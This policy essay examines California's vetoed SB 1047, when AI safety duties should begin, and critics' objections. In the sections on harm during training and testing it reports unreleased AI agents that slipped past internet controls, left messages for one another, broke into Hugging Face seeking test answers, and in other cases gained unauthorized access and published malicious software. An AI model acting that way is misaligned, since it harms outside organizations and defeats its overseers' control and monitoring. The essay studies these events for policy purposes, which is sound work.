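SB 1047 would have required a developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2026. The auditor would have had access to unredacted documents and would have reported on the developer's compliance, its internal controls and the authority of the senior staff in charge. The developer would then have had to publish a redacted report and send it to the attorney general. Auditors would have checked whether the developer had met the bill's requirements, but would not necessarily have tested a model. The Government Operations Agency would have had until 1 January 2027 to issue binding rules for audits, so the 2026 audits might have had to rely on "best practices" when hardly any existed.

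The 72-hour limit for reporting a safety incident to the attorney general ran from the moment the developer learned of it, or learned enough to reasonably believe that it had happened. An incident had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, in one of four ways:

- a model acting autonomously, other than at a user's request
- theft, escape, accidental release or misuse of the weights, or unauthorized access to them
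- critical failure of technical or administrative controls
- unauthorized use of a model to cause or materially enable a critical harm

All but the last of these incidents could easily happen during training. If a company had discovered that intruders had copied a half-trained model, it would have had to report the theft within 72 hours. Under BIS's quarterly schedule, BIS might not have learned of it for months.

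A company may fail to recognize an incident or be tempted not to report it, so the bill protected employees who went to the attorney general or the state's Labor Commissioner. A developer could not prevent or punish such a disclosure if the employee had reasonable cause to believe that the company was violating its safety duties, or that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The second ground applied even if the company had broken no law and the model was too small to be a covered model. Contractors, corporate officers and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks had the same protection. Developers also had to offer an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to anyone who had raised a concern, and share the disclosures at least quarterly with officers and directors who were not implicated in them. If no outsider could use a model, these employees might have been the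 state's only source of information about it that did not depend on the company's management or its auditor.

The bill also placed duties on anyone who operated a large computing cluster and rented it to others. Its definition of a cluster was nearly the same as the order's, but the machines did not have to be in a single datacenter. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator had to do the following:

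- collect the customer's identity, payment details and business purpose
- assess whether the customer intended to train such a model
- keep a record of the internet addresses from which the customer connected
- be able to shut down promptly any resources the customer was using to train or run models

A developer training on rented machines and its cloud provider would each have had a separate means of shutdown. The provider would have kept records of its own compliance for seven years and given them to the attorney general only on request. According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, it would not have had to hand over its customer records. A developer with its own cluster would have had no provider to check on it, and the bill, unlike the executive order, did not require cluster owners to report their hardware.

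### Penalties and court orders

If the attorney general sued a developer, the maximum civil penalty was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30% for any later one. For a model trained with $200 million of compute, the limits were $20 million and $60 million. The maximum did not depend on revenue, so it was the same for an unreleased model as for a popular product that had cost as much to train.

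The attorney general could obtain these penalties only for violations that took place in 2026 or later and that caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or constituted an imminent risk or threat to public safety. The harm did not have to be a critical harm. Brookings reports that Anthropic had asked for this restriction and judges that it significantly reduced the bill's protective power. But the article slightly overstates the restriction when it describes the attorney general as unable to sue until critical harm was imminent or had occurred. The final text listed injunctions and declaratory relief (a court's ruling on whether a company is violating the law) as separate remedies that did not depend on harm or an imminent threat. The same list included damages and attorney's fees.

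The duties that fell due earliest would probably have been the hardest to enforce. If a company had started a covered run without writing a protocol, but nobody had been hurt and the model could not yet do anything dangerous, the attorney general could not have obtained a penalty. The attorney general could still have asked a court to declare that the company was violating the law, or to order it to write the protocol and perhaps to stop training until it had. Calvin notes that California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, and calls this standard "high but reachable when truly necessary". It seems hard to reach in this case, because a model has almost no capabilities at the start of a run, and the attorney general would have had to persuade a judge that a missing document threatened irreparable injury months later.

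Some smaller provisions made evasion harder. A company could not shift its liability to customers by contract. A court could hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they had purposely and unreasonably structured themselves to limit liability and this would have frustrated recovery. A developer therefore could not safely have put its training runs in a subsidiary with no assets. Cluster operators could be fined even if no harm had occurred, up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones, with a limit of $10 million for related violations.

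### How the bill treated a model that was never released

Whether a duty applied to an unreleased model depended on the duty, and sometimes on whether the company was using the model for its own work:

| Duty | Trained, then only tested | Used only inside the company | Released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security, shutdown capability and protocol before training | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yearly audit from 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
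| Incident reports within 72 hours | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Assessment and safeguards before use | No | Yes | Yes |
| Compliance statement within 30 days of first use or release | No | Yes | Yes |
| Further compliance statement every year | No | Unclear | Yes |
| Period for keeping the protocol, test results and audit reports | Unclear | Unclear | While available, plus five years |

The yearly compliance statement was due only while a model, or a derivative under the developer's control, remained in "commercial or public use" or available for it. The law firm Covington's summary on its blog, Inside Global Tech, omits this condition and describes the statement as due every year after the first use. A company that uses a model to write code for its products is arguably putting it to commercial use, so the statements would have continued. But legislators had replaced similar words elsewhere in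 the bill with the broader phrase about training and evaluation, but not here, and a court could have inferred that they meant the yearly statement to cover less. Under that reading, the attorney general would have received one statement about an internal model and, apart from the audit reports, no updates as the company improved it.

SB 1047's record-keeping rules were poorly suited to unreleased models. The bill required a developer to keep its unredacted protocol, test results and audit reports for as long as the model was available for commercial or public use, plus five years. It is not clear when the five years would have begun for a model that was never made available, or whether the developer would have had to keep the records at all. The developer would still have needed a current protocol to follow and recent documents to show its auditor. But suppose it used a model internally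 for a year, replaced it and deleted the test results. If investigators later suspected that the old model had helped someone inside the company plan an attack, they might have had no record of what the developer knew about the model's capabilities, and no clear violation to charge.

The audits and the yearly re-evaluation of safeguards could have lasted longer than anyone intended, because they applied to "a developer of a covered model" and the bill set no end date. Under a literal reading, a company that trained one covered model and never used it would have had to pay for an audit every year. BIS's proposed rule, by contrast, gave inactive companies a way to stop reporting.

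The bill's geographical reach was also uncertain for these models. Morgan Lewis' *California's SB 1047 Would Impose New Safety Requirements for Developers* (2024) described it as covering any developer that offered its services in California, wherever it was headquartered. The bill's text did not say where a developer had to be located or do business. A company that trained a model in Texas and kept it there might have argued that the bill did not apply because it offered no services in California.

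SB 1047's safety duties did not apply to products or services where they would strictly conflict with the terms of a federal contract. If a developer used the same model for anything outside that contract, such as its own research, the duties applied to that use.

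## The case for duties that begin before release

SB 1047's supporters defended it mostly as a modest safety law, and only some of their reasons concerned when its duties should begin. In August 2024, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation of this technology" in their *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024). That is a reason to have a law, but it applies equally to one whose duties begin at release.

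Bengio (2024), in *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, came closer to addressing timing. He gave the example of an openly published model that people were using to generate child pornography and that nobody could take back. With much more capable models on the way, he wrote, "we cannot wait for their open release before acting". The supporters' guide *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* argued that no existing model had the extreme capabilities the bill addressed, but models trained in the next couple of years might, so developers needed to start taking precautions when they trained them.

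After the veto, METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, made the argument about timing more fully in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (METR, 2025). Testing before sale makes sense for a car or a toy, which mainly endangers the people who use it, but a powerful AI model can harm the public while only its developer has it.

People who favor early duties disagree about how much to require. The executive order required only reports, and Charnock and colleagues also focus on disclosure, through public documents and private reports to regulators. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, and the bill's three sponsors (the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice) wanted precautions as well. Hinton wanted "legislation with real teeth". METR asks for both reports and precautions, and thinks developers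 should also forecast a model's capabilities and avoid building it if they could not handle it safely. Neither measure went that far. The disagreement matters because different arguments for early duties support different requirements. A report may help a government prepare for an attack, for example, but preventing theft from a datacenter takes security precautions.

### Theft of the weights

A developer can end most risks from a model by ending the activity that causes them, for example by withdrawing public access or telling its staff to stop using the model. But METR points out that stopping a training run does not remove the risk of theft, because the weights still exist. It argues that "even storing a powerful AI's weights could pose an unacceptable security threat", and that testing a model before release does little to address this threat. It compares developers to researchers studying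 dangerous pathogens, who must secure their laboratories long before anyone uses the results.

A company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model already has good reason to guard it, but its own loss from a theft is limited to roughly what the model is worth to it. If the thieves use the model to build a weapon, other people bear most of the harm, so the company may spend less on security than the public would want. This seems a good argument for a security duty, but a weaker one for requiring reports, which could even help a thief by revealing what there is to steal. METR concedes that keeping a model secret gives it some protection.

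### Harm during training, testing and internal use

METR also argued that a developer's staff might misuse a model before release, and that AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) might pursue goals nobody had given them. Such agents might sabotage research or copy their weights to outside computers, possibly even during training. These were mostly predictions in January 2025, but in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that models being tested had broken into other organizations' systems.

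OpenAI's incident happened while the company was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had turned off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. An internal research model did most of this.

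The trouble had started during training in May, when agents found ways to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet, although OpenAI had not given them access to either. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this late that month, but the staff who later handled the security response did not understand its significance. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and the staff on call advised that the test need not stop. The break-in at Hugging Face followed between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it with Hugging Face the next day.

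Anthropic then searched its own records. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026), it reported three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems during tests, the earliest in April. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left it open. In one case, a model reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three organizations, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth case, from January, which the first search had missed.

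Most of the models involved were unreleased at the time:

| Model | Incident | Released at the time? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal research model | Hugging Face, July | No, and OpenAI never meant to release it |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Hugging Face, July | Available to customers by August, but tested with fewer safeguards |
| A second internal OpenAI model | OpenAI's own research systems, July | No, and OpenAI never meant to release it |
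| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Found by Anthropic in August | No |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos 5 | Found by Anthropic in July | Probably not, since Anthropic runs these tests before release |
| Anthropic's internal research model | Found by Anthropic in July | No |

If Newsom had signed SB 1047 and all of these had been covered models, which some may not have been, their developers would have needed security measures, a shutdown capability and a protocol before training. The tests would not have triggered the duty to assess a model and add safeguards before its first use, because the bill exempted reasonable evaluation. OpenAI's research model might still have triggered that duty, since a small number of staff used it for internal research. That would have depended on whether they were studying the model itself or using it to study something else.

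The 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents could have made the most difference. If the 72 hours had started when OpenAI's team noticed the agents' behavior in late May, the attorney general would have received a report about six weeks before the break-in. But a company had to report an incident only if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. An agent that goes online to look for a missing file does not obviously increase the risk of $500 million in damage, so OpenAI could plausibly have decided it had nothing to report.

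The reporting deadline would have changed little in Anthropic's case. The company found the first three incidents on 24 July, told its evaluation partner and the affected organizations on 27 July, and published its account on 30 July. A report to the attorney general would have been due by 27 July, if the incidents qualified at all. The longer delay was the roughly three months before anyone noticed the April incident, and a company cannot report an incident it has not discovered. A protocol requiring prompt review of test records might have helped, but SB 1047 let developers decide whether to include that requirement.

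The executive order would probably have been slower. Under BIS's proposed rule, OpenAI might have had to declare its May and June training runs in April if they were large enough. Its next notice would have been due on 15 July, two days after the break-in ended, and OpenAI would not have had to mention the agents' behavior in it unless BIS asked.

Skeptics can reply that these were ordinary computer security failures, which better test environments would have prevented. Anthropic took a similar view in July, describing its incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. By September it instead thought that its models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing, and that Mythos 5 had behaved recklessly despite considerable evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic's auditing before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe.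 Still, the company believes that properly isolated test environments would have prevented all of the incidents, which supports the skeptics' practical point.

The incidents are also a problem for supporters of early duties, because the tests that went wrong were themselves safety measures. A law that required more testing before release would have created more opportunities for this kind of accident. Having a government run the tests would not necessarily prevent such accidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the internet during the institute's own tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access. The best answer is probably to pair a duty to test with a duty to secure the test. SB 1047's security requirement mainly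 addressed what people might do to a model, so it is less suited to a model breaking out of its test environment.

### Models that a developer never releases

A developer can avoid a law that applies only at release by keeping its model internal. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer from the safety organization Apollo Research, argues that the most advanced future systems will first be used inside the companies that develop them, and warns that companies may scale back their external releases. For example, OpenAI's research model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but a law triggered by release would never have applied to it, whatever it could do.

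Outsiders would also find it hard to notice the problem. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* points out that regulators can observe signals from a public release but get none from internal use. The paper mentions that companies might use advanced systems to moderate content, analyze users' private data or tune the algorithms that hold people's attention. A model could then affect millions of people who don't know it exists. A company might gain even more by using its best model to speed up its own AI research.

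Developers have a commercial reason to release models, because an unreleased model earns nothing directly. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that both companies were preparing to go public and wanted to convince investors that their businesses were growing fast. OpenAI had decided that its Astra model's cybersecurity abilities had reached its "critical" threshold. It still planned to release the model broadly, but would at first limit the most powerful of those abilities to trusted testers. So the public may get a model while only the developer and a few others can use its most dangerous abilities.

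This argument does not show that duties must begin before training. A duty that began at first internal use would also cover a model the company never released, and by then there would be a trained model to test. But it would not cover accidents during training and testing, and it would not have covered the start of OpenAI's troubles in May.

### A shutdown capability before anyone needs it

Bengio welcomed SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut down quickly any models under their control. Once a model starts doing harm, it is too late to design a way of stopping it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that its amendments let developers build the shutdown capability into the hardware that trained or ran a model, without changing the model.

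OpenAI's experience gives some support for planning ahead. After linking its models to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July, it reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the research model's family. Two days later it stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives. On 29 July it shut down one more version from the same family, which it had since found. SB 1047 would have required the company to be able to do all of this "promptly", and a developer can do that only if it knows which copies are running.

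But OpenAI's main problem was that it could have stopped the test on 27 June and its staff decided that this was unnecessary. A legal duty to have an off switch would not have made them use it. The shutdown conditions in each developer's protocol would have come closer to dealing with this. OpenAI has since adopted a similar condition for the most severe alerts, and expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

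### Time for governments to prepare

A government that first learns of a dangerous capability when a model goes on sale has little time to respond. The Assembly committee quoted a warning from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that waiting for concrete harms "will almost certainly result in regulation being too late". Bengio, Hinton and their co-signers accepted that the nature and timing of the risks were uncertain, but wrote that "it would be irresponsible to be underprepared" if the risks materialized.

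By August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies had warned in an open letter that organizations had only months to prepare for cyberattacks that used AI (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026).

The best evidence that early warning has value came in December. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), the two companies announced that researchers at each, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws were in the underlying mathematics and had always been there. The companies told the US government, which referred to the discoveries in an announcement on 2 December, three days before the joint statement. Both companies also brought forward their own switch to newer cryptography, from several years away to the first half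 of 2027. If they had said nothing until they released the models, other organizations would have had less time to switch. The discoveries also strengthen the argument about theft, since anyone who stole such a model might be able to find the same weaknesses.

Neither measure would clearly have required this warning. Under SB 1047 the discoveries would probably not have counted as safety incidents, because researchers made them during tests and nobody had stolen or misused a model. The executive order came closer because it required companies to report red-team results on whether a model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities. But these flaws were mathematical, so a company might have argued that they were not software vulnerabilities. BIS could have asked about them under the fourth subject in its proposed rule, but perhaps not until the next quarter.

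The companies told the government anyway, well over a year after the order ended. Opponents can fairly cite this as a success for voluntary disclosure, but it is hard to know how great a success it was. The companies say they reported the weaknesses "promptly" but have withheld the exact dates of the discoveries, so the public cannot tell whether that meant days or weeks. A legal deadline would at least have let the government enforce prompt reporting. It would matter more for a company that expected the news to delay a profitable release.

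### How much voluntary policies already cover

Supporters of SB 1047 acknowledged that leading companies already did much of what it required. Bengio wrote that its requirements closely matched commitments that many of them had made to the White House and at an AI summit in Seoul. The supporters' guide noted that many developers already tested their models' capabilities and had safety protocols. In a statement reported in Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024), employees of the companies called it "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test whether their most powerful models could cause severe harm, and to implement reasonable safeguards.

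This overlap helps show that the bill would not have been very costly, but it also raises the question of why it was needed. Wiener answered in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* that voluntary commitments are "not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public". Bengio objected to letting companies "grade their own homework" and wanted legal duties to put competitors on an equal footing.

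The record of 2026 partly supports the companies. After the July incident, OpenAI locked away the research model's weights, paused some of its training and published a detailed account of what went wrong. Anthropic eventually searched about 481 million records for similar incidents. Companies have also given outside researchers access that no law required. Podcast host Robert Wiblin describes a METR study of what newly trained models could get away with inside the companies that built them. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic all cooperated, and Anthropic let a tester work inside the company for three weeks while imagining himself as a malicious version of Claude.

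OpenAI had not applied its safeguards consistently. It used software to monitor the written reasoning of models in many training runs, but not in the tests that led to the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. SB 1047 would have required the company to use such a system only if its protocol had promised monitoring during tests, or if a court had decided that reasonable care required it.

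Voluntary access for investigators also depends on the company's terms. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That excluded the training runs in May and the alert in June, the events most relevant to whether duties should begin before release. Anthropic agreed to broader terms, giving METR access to records from outside the period of Anthropic's incidents and an initial eight weeks to study them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious in depth.

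Bengio's point about competitors may be the hardest for defenders of voluntary policies to answer. OpenAI kept its largest planned round of reinforcement learning on hold while it checked its safeguards, and says the work came "at significant cost and delays to frontier research". A rival that ignored similar warnings would have avoided that expense and delay, and might have gained customers. A law could have set the same minimum standard for every developer it covered. It would have done less about developers abroad, and Anthropic and OpenAI wrote in December that "American labs are not the only research labs".

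## The case for regulating release and use instead of training

Most opponents of SB 1047 agreed that AI needed some rules, but wanted them to apply to what people did with a model. The argument for waiting is fairly strong, because the same model can draft a contract, screen job applicants or help plan a cyberattack, and during training neither its developer nor a regulator knows which of these things people will do with it. Once people are using it, a regulator can examine actual uses and concentrate on those in which mistakes hurt people. Until then companies can experiment freely, and the public loses little if most experiments are harmless.

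Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with investments in nearly 100 AI companies, made the point about timing most directly in a letter to Wiener on 2 August. The firm argued that American technology companies owed their success partly to their freedom to research, invent and publish before selling anything. It noted that even strict product liability applies only to a company that sells or distributes a defective product, whereas SB 1047 would have bound developers "even if they never commercialize or sell their AI model publicly". The firm described the bill correctly, and its account of the software industry is roughly right. But some other industries have long had duties that apply before sale, such as registering new drugs before clinical trials.

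### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Newsom's veto message contains several objections, and only some of them favor regulating use.

He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. Smaller, specialized models might be equally or more dangerous, he argued, and a law that ignored them could give the public "a false sense of security". The final text was open to this criticism because, unlike the executive order, it had no lower threshold for models trained on biological data. But the criticism is a reason to cover more models or choose them differently, and has no bearing on whether duties should begin before release.

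Newsom's complaint about how a system is used favors the critics' approach. He wrote that the bill did not take into account whether a system worked in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. The final text partly supports this. The duties in section 22603(b) would have begun with a model's first real use, but the kind of use would have made no difference. Using a model to fix payroll software would have required the same assessment as using it to run a power station.

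However, the setting in which a model is used matters less for the harms that SB 1047 addressed than for a wrongly refused loan or a leaked medical record. A model offered only as a source of recipes may still be able to explain how to make a nerve agent, and a thief who copies its weights can use them for anything.

Newsom also wanted rules based on evidence, including "an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. He pointed to the national security guidance that the US AI Safety Institute was developing, to his administration's study of AI threats to California's infrastructure, and to more than a dozen bills he had signed in the previous 30 days on specific, known risks. He wanted any framework to keep pace with the technology. The yearly updates to SB 1047's compute thresholds would have helped, but the state agency could not have replaced the thresholds with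 a test based on use.

In his veto message, Newsom disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve, accepted that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe, and wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted". Fortune (2024) reported that he wanted a future bill to focus only on AI deployed in high-risk environments, but he did not go that far in the message, and he did not object there to duties that begin before release. He could have signed a law with duties during training without contradicting the message, if the law had used better evidence to decide which models to cover.

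### A general tool and the people who misuse it

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and investor who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, argued in TIME's *The Problem With California's AI Bill* (2024) that legislators should regulate applications of AI rather than the technology itself. He compared a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He argued that it makes more sense to regulate the blender than its motor, and that no motor maker can guarantee that nobody will use its motors in a bomb. He preferred measures such as a bill against fake pornography that had passed the US Senate and federal action against fake product reviews.

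Several critics went further and wrote that SB 1047 would make developers liable for other people's crimes. Li (2024) wrote in *'The Godmother of AI'*, an opinion article for Fortune, that the bill held both whoever misused a model and its original developer liable. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024), in a letter for a coalition of business groups, compared this to making an engine's designer "automatically liable" for any dangerous car built with it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed Li's reading in an open letter.

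The final text supports Marcus. A developer would have been liable only for violating its own duties, most of which required reasonable care and none a guarantee. Only the attorney general could have sued over those duties. A developer that took reasonable care and followed its protocol would have owed nothing under the bill if a terrorist misused its model. Automated phishing campaigns, which the Chamber wrote were included in "critical harm," would have counted only if the damage reached the bill's very high threshold.

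A stronger objection is that developers could be judged in hindsight. In *AI's Cloudy Path to Zero Emissions*, published in his newsletter, Ng (2024) imagined a developer who released a model with safeguards that seemed reasonable, and a jury that decided years later, after views had shifted, that they were not. Under the bill's final text, courts would have had to consider how a developer's protocol compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models. This would have given developers some guidance, but the bill also made the comparison "not conclusive".

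Andreessen Horowitz argued that the bill added little, because federal law already made it a crime to create weapons of mass destruction or carry out large cyberattacks. Those laws punish people the police can identify and arrest, which may not include a foreign intelligence service or an attacker who dies in the attack. They also fit poorly when AI agents cause harm on their own. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, nobody had told them to, so there was no misuser to hold responsible and the comparison with a motor does not hold.

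Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, both California Democrats, proposed a better alternative for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons: concentrating on federal controls over the physical tools that people need to build them (Lofgren and Eshoo, 2024). Such controls would work whether an attacker had used an American model, a foreign one or none at all. They would do much less against cyberattacks, which need no special materials.

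### Whether developers would stop publishing weights

The most common objection was that the bill would deter developers from releasing open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. In a letter of 7 August published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Lofgren pointed out that smaller companies could use advanced models only because bigger ones had made them available. If the law held the bigger companies liable for misuse, they would naturally stop releasing their models. Eight California members of Congress, including Lofgren and Eshoo, told Newsom a week later that developers could not reasonably be expected to "completely control what end users do with their products", according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024). Mozilla (2024), writing with the research group EleutherAI and Hugging Face, supported the bill's goals but feared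 that it would harm the open-source community. Ng added that open models let academics study advanced systems and find their flaws, so having fewer open models could reduce safety.

Li's version of this objection was that programmers would hesitate to build on a model if somebody could shut it down by deleting it from their computers. Legislators had already tried to address this in June by exempting models under licenses that the owner did not grant at its discretion, according to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*. The final amendments resolved the issue by limiting full shutdown to models that the developer controlled.

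Lofgren raised a related concern that no entrepreneur would build a product on a model whose developer "could pull the plug at any time". That concern still applied to companies that used a model through its developer's servers. But such a developer can already withdraw access, so the bill would have added only the possibility that a court or the developer's own protocol would require it to.

The duties concerning derivatives were a more serious obstacle to open release, and the August amendments did not remove them. Even an unmodified copy on a stranger's computer counted as a derivative. The bill limited some duties, such as shutdown and incident reporting, to derivatives under the developer's control, but other duties in Section 22603 had no such limit. Before release, a developer had to take reasonable care to prevent derivatives from causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and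 it could not release the model if there was an unreasonable risk that a derivative would do so. Its testing procedure also had to assess later modifications, including the removal of safeguards.

Suppose tests showed that a model contained the knowledge needed to make a nerve agent but reliably refused to explain how. A developer that kept the weights private could have released the model with those refusals, monitored its customers and closed suspicious accounts, and a court might well have found these precautions reasonable. A developer that published the weights could have done none of this once a user had trained the refusals away. It would probably have had to show that the model lacked the dangerous knowledge. The same model could therefore have been lawful to offer as a service but unlawful to publish.

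According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), Wiener argued that the bill encouraged developers to reduce risks early without unduly burdening the open ecosystem, and he cited its $10 million threshold for fine-tuning. The threshold protected people who adapted a model more than it protected the company that published it. The Chamber gave the example of a third party who fine-tunes a model on weapons data that the developer never used. If the fine-tuning cost $50,000, the third party would have had no duties under the bill, but the attorney general could still have argued that the original model materially enabled any resulting harm. In an interview for Stanford Law School's *Is a "Rogue AI" Catastrophe Coming?*, the law professor Mark Lemley said that the amendments had helped, but that compliance would still be "a significant burden" for open-source developers.

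The bill would have discouraged some open releases. That could be justified if the models were dangerous enough, because nobody can recall published weights. Lofgren accepted that the risks might justify the precaution, but thought the evidence suggested they didn't. She cited a July 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, which advised the government to monitor open-weight models but not restrict them for the time being.

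This objection is also less relevant to when duties should begin than its prominence suggests. The provisions that burdened open-weight developers most applied at release, so a law whose duties began only then could have deterred them just as much.

### Costs for smaller companies

Critics also expected the bill to protect the largest companies from competition. Andreessen Horowitz wrote that big software companies had "armies of lawyers" while startups would have to hire expensive outside counsel. Lofgren and Eshoo feared that if only a few firms had to comply, those firms could influence the regulators.

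Few startups would have had direct duties. The bill's final text required a company to spend $100 million on computing power for a single model, so raising well over that amount, as Andreessen Horowitz pointed out many startups had, would not have been enough. The threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations applied only to fine-tuning a model that was already covered. The firm counted three existing models above it and expected the number to at least triple within a year, but none of the three had been made that way. The bill placed these duties on developers, which it defined by the size of their own training or fine-tuning, so some people who modified a covered model would not have been "subject to the law", contrary to the firm's claim.

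Li's concern for universities has a similar weakness. She acknowledged that academic models fell below the threshold, but warned that greater public investment could push them over it. The bill would have covered a private university that spent more than $100 million training one model, but apparently not a public one, because its definition of a "person" included only individuals and nongovernmental organizations.

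Developers close to the threshold would still have faced some uncertainty. A coalition that included the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, noted that cloud providers negotiate prices individually, so an "average market price" would be hard to establish. Its letter, R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024), concluded that this left developers "subject to regulatory whim". That seems exaggerated, because the bill let each developer make its own reasonable assessment.

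The concern about influence is harder to dismiss. One of the nine seats on the Board of Frontier Models would have gone to a member of the AI industry, although board members could not have had a financial interest in a company the board regulated. But large companies did not act as though the bill would protect them. Meta opposed it, and OpenAI argued that the issue should be left to the federal government.

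The larger effect on startups would have been indirect. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* explained that many startups use open-weight models because they cannot afford to train their own. If Meta had stopped publishing weights, these startups would have had to pay a competitor for access or use weaker models. The argument about incumbents is therefore only about as strong as the argument about open weights.

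### Objections to earlier drafts

Some of the best-known criticisms were accurate when made but did not apply to the bill that Newsom vetoed. Most of the relevant changes came in August, and Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) listed the main ones. Ng's earlier article, *Blenders Versus Bombs*, criticized a "hazardous capability" category that legislators later dropped.

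| Objection to a draft | Critic | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Executives risked perjury charges over statements about uncertain dangers | Andreessen Horowitz, Ng | No perjury provision |
| A new Frontier Model Division would have too much power | Andreessen Horowitz, Ng | No such division; an existing agency would update thresholds, with the board's approval |
| Fine-tuning a covered model could create duties at any cost | Andreessen Horowitz | Only above $10 million |
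| Nobody knew what "reasonable assurance" of safety meant | Andreessen Horowitz | "Reasonable care", a familiar standard in negligence law |
| Competitors could obtain confidential reports through public records requests | Andreessen Horowitz | Protocols and audit reports sent to the attorney general were exempt |

Ng acknowledged in August that the removal of the perjury provision and the new dollar thresholds had made the bill "less bad". Lofgren and Eshoo welcomed the new public reporting requirements and supported the whistleblower protections. The Chamber's letter of 6 September, a week after the final vote, mistakenly objected that cloud providers would have to predict whether a customer intended to "deploy" a covered model. The final text required them to assess only whether the customer intended to train one.

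Meta's main complaint was that the bill created "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", because nobody had agreed on benchmarks for the safety tests it required. The company wrote this in a June letter quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. The amendments did not create any benchmarks, so the complaint still applied, and it would have applied equally to tests just before release.

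### Whether unreleased models had done any harm

In 2024 the R Street coalition called the harms the bill aimed to prevent "entirely theoretical" and wrote that nobody had used a foundation model to cause mass casualties. Lofgren thought the bill neglected problems Californians already had, such as discrimination, misinformation and fake pornography. These problems mostly arise when people use a model, so rules on use suit them well.

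The incidents of 2026 weaken this argument, since unreleased models broke into the systems of real organizations. One of the victims, Hugging Face, had co-signed Mozilla's letter two years earlier. But the harm fell far short of the bill's definition of critical harm, and the R Street coalition's narrower claim was about mass casualties. A critic can reasonably say that the incidents justify better security for tests but not everything in SB 1047.

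### What the critics did after the veto

Lofgren commended the veto and repeated that a framework for AI risk should rest on empirical data (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto of Over Restrictive California AI Bill*). Newsom set up a working group on frontier models and, according to Fortune, chose Li to lead it. Fortune also noted that Li's AI company, World Labs, had raised $230 million.

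The group's work strengthened the case for some regulation. Senator Scott Wiener's office issued a press release on the group's report, quoting its finding that companies' own reporting revealed "concerning capability jumps across threat categories". This was close to the evidence about trends that Newsom had asked for. Wiener presented his next bill, SB 53, as a way to turn the companies' voluntary safety commitments into law.

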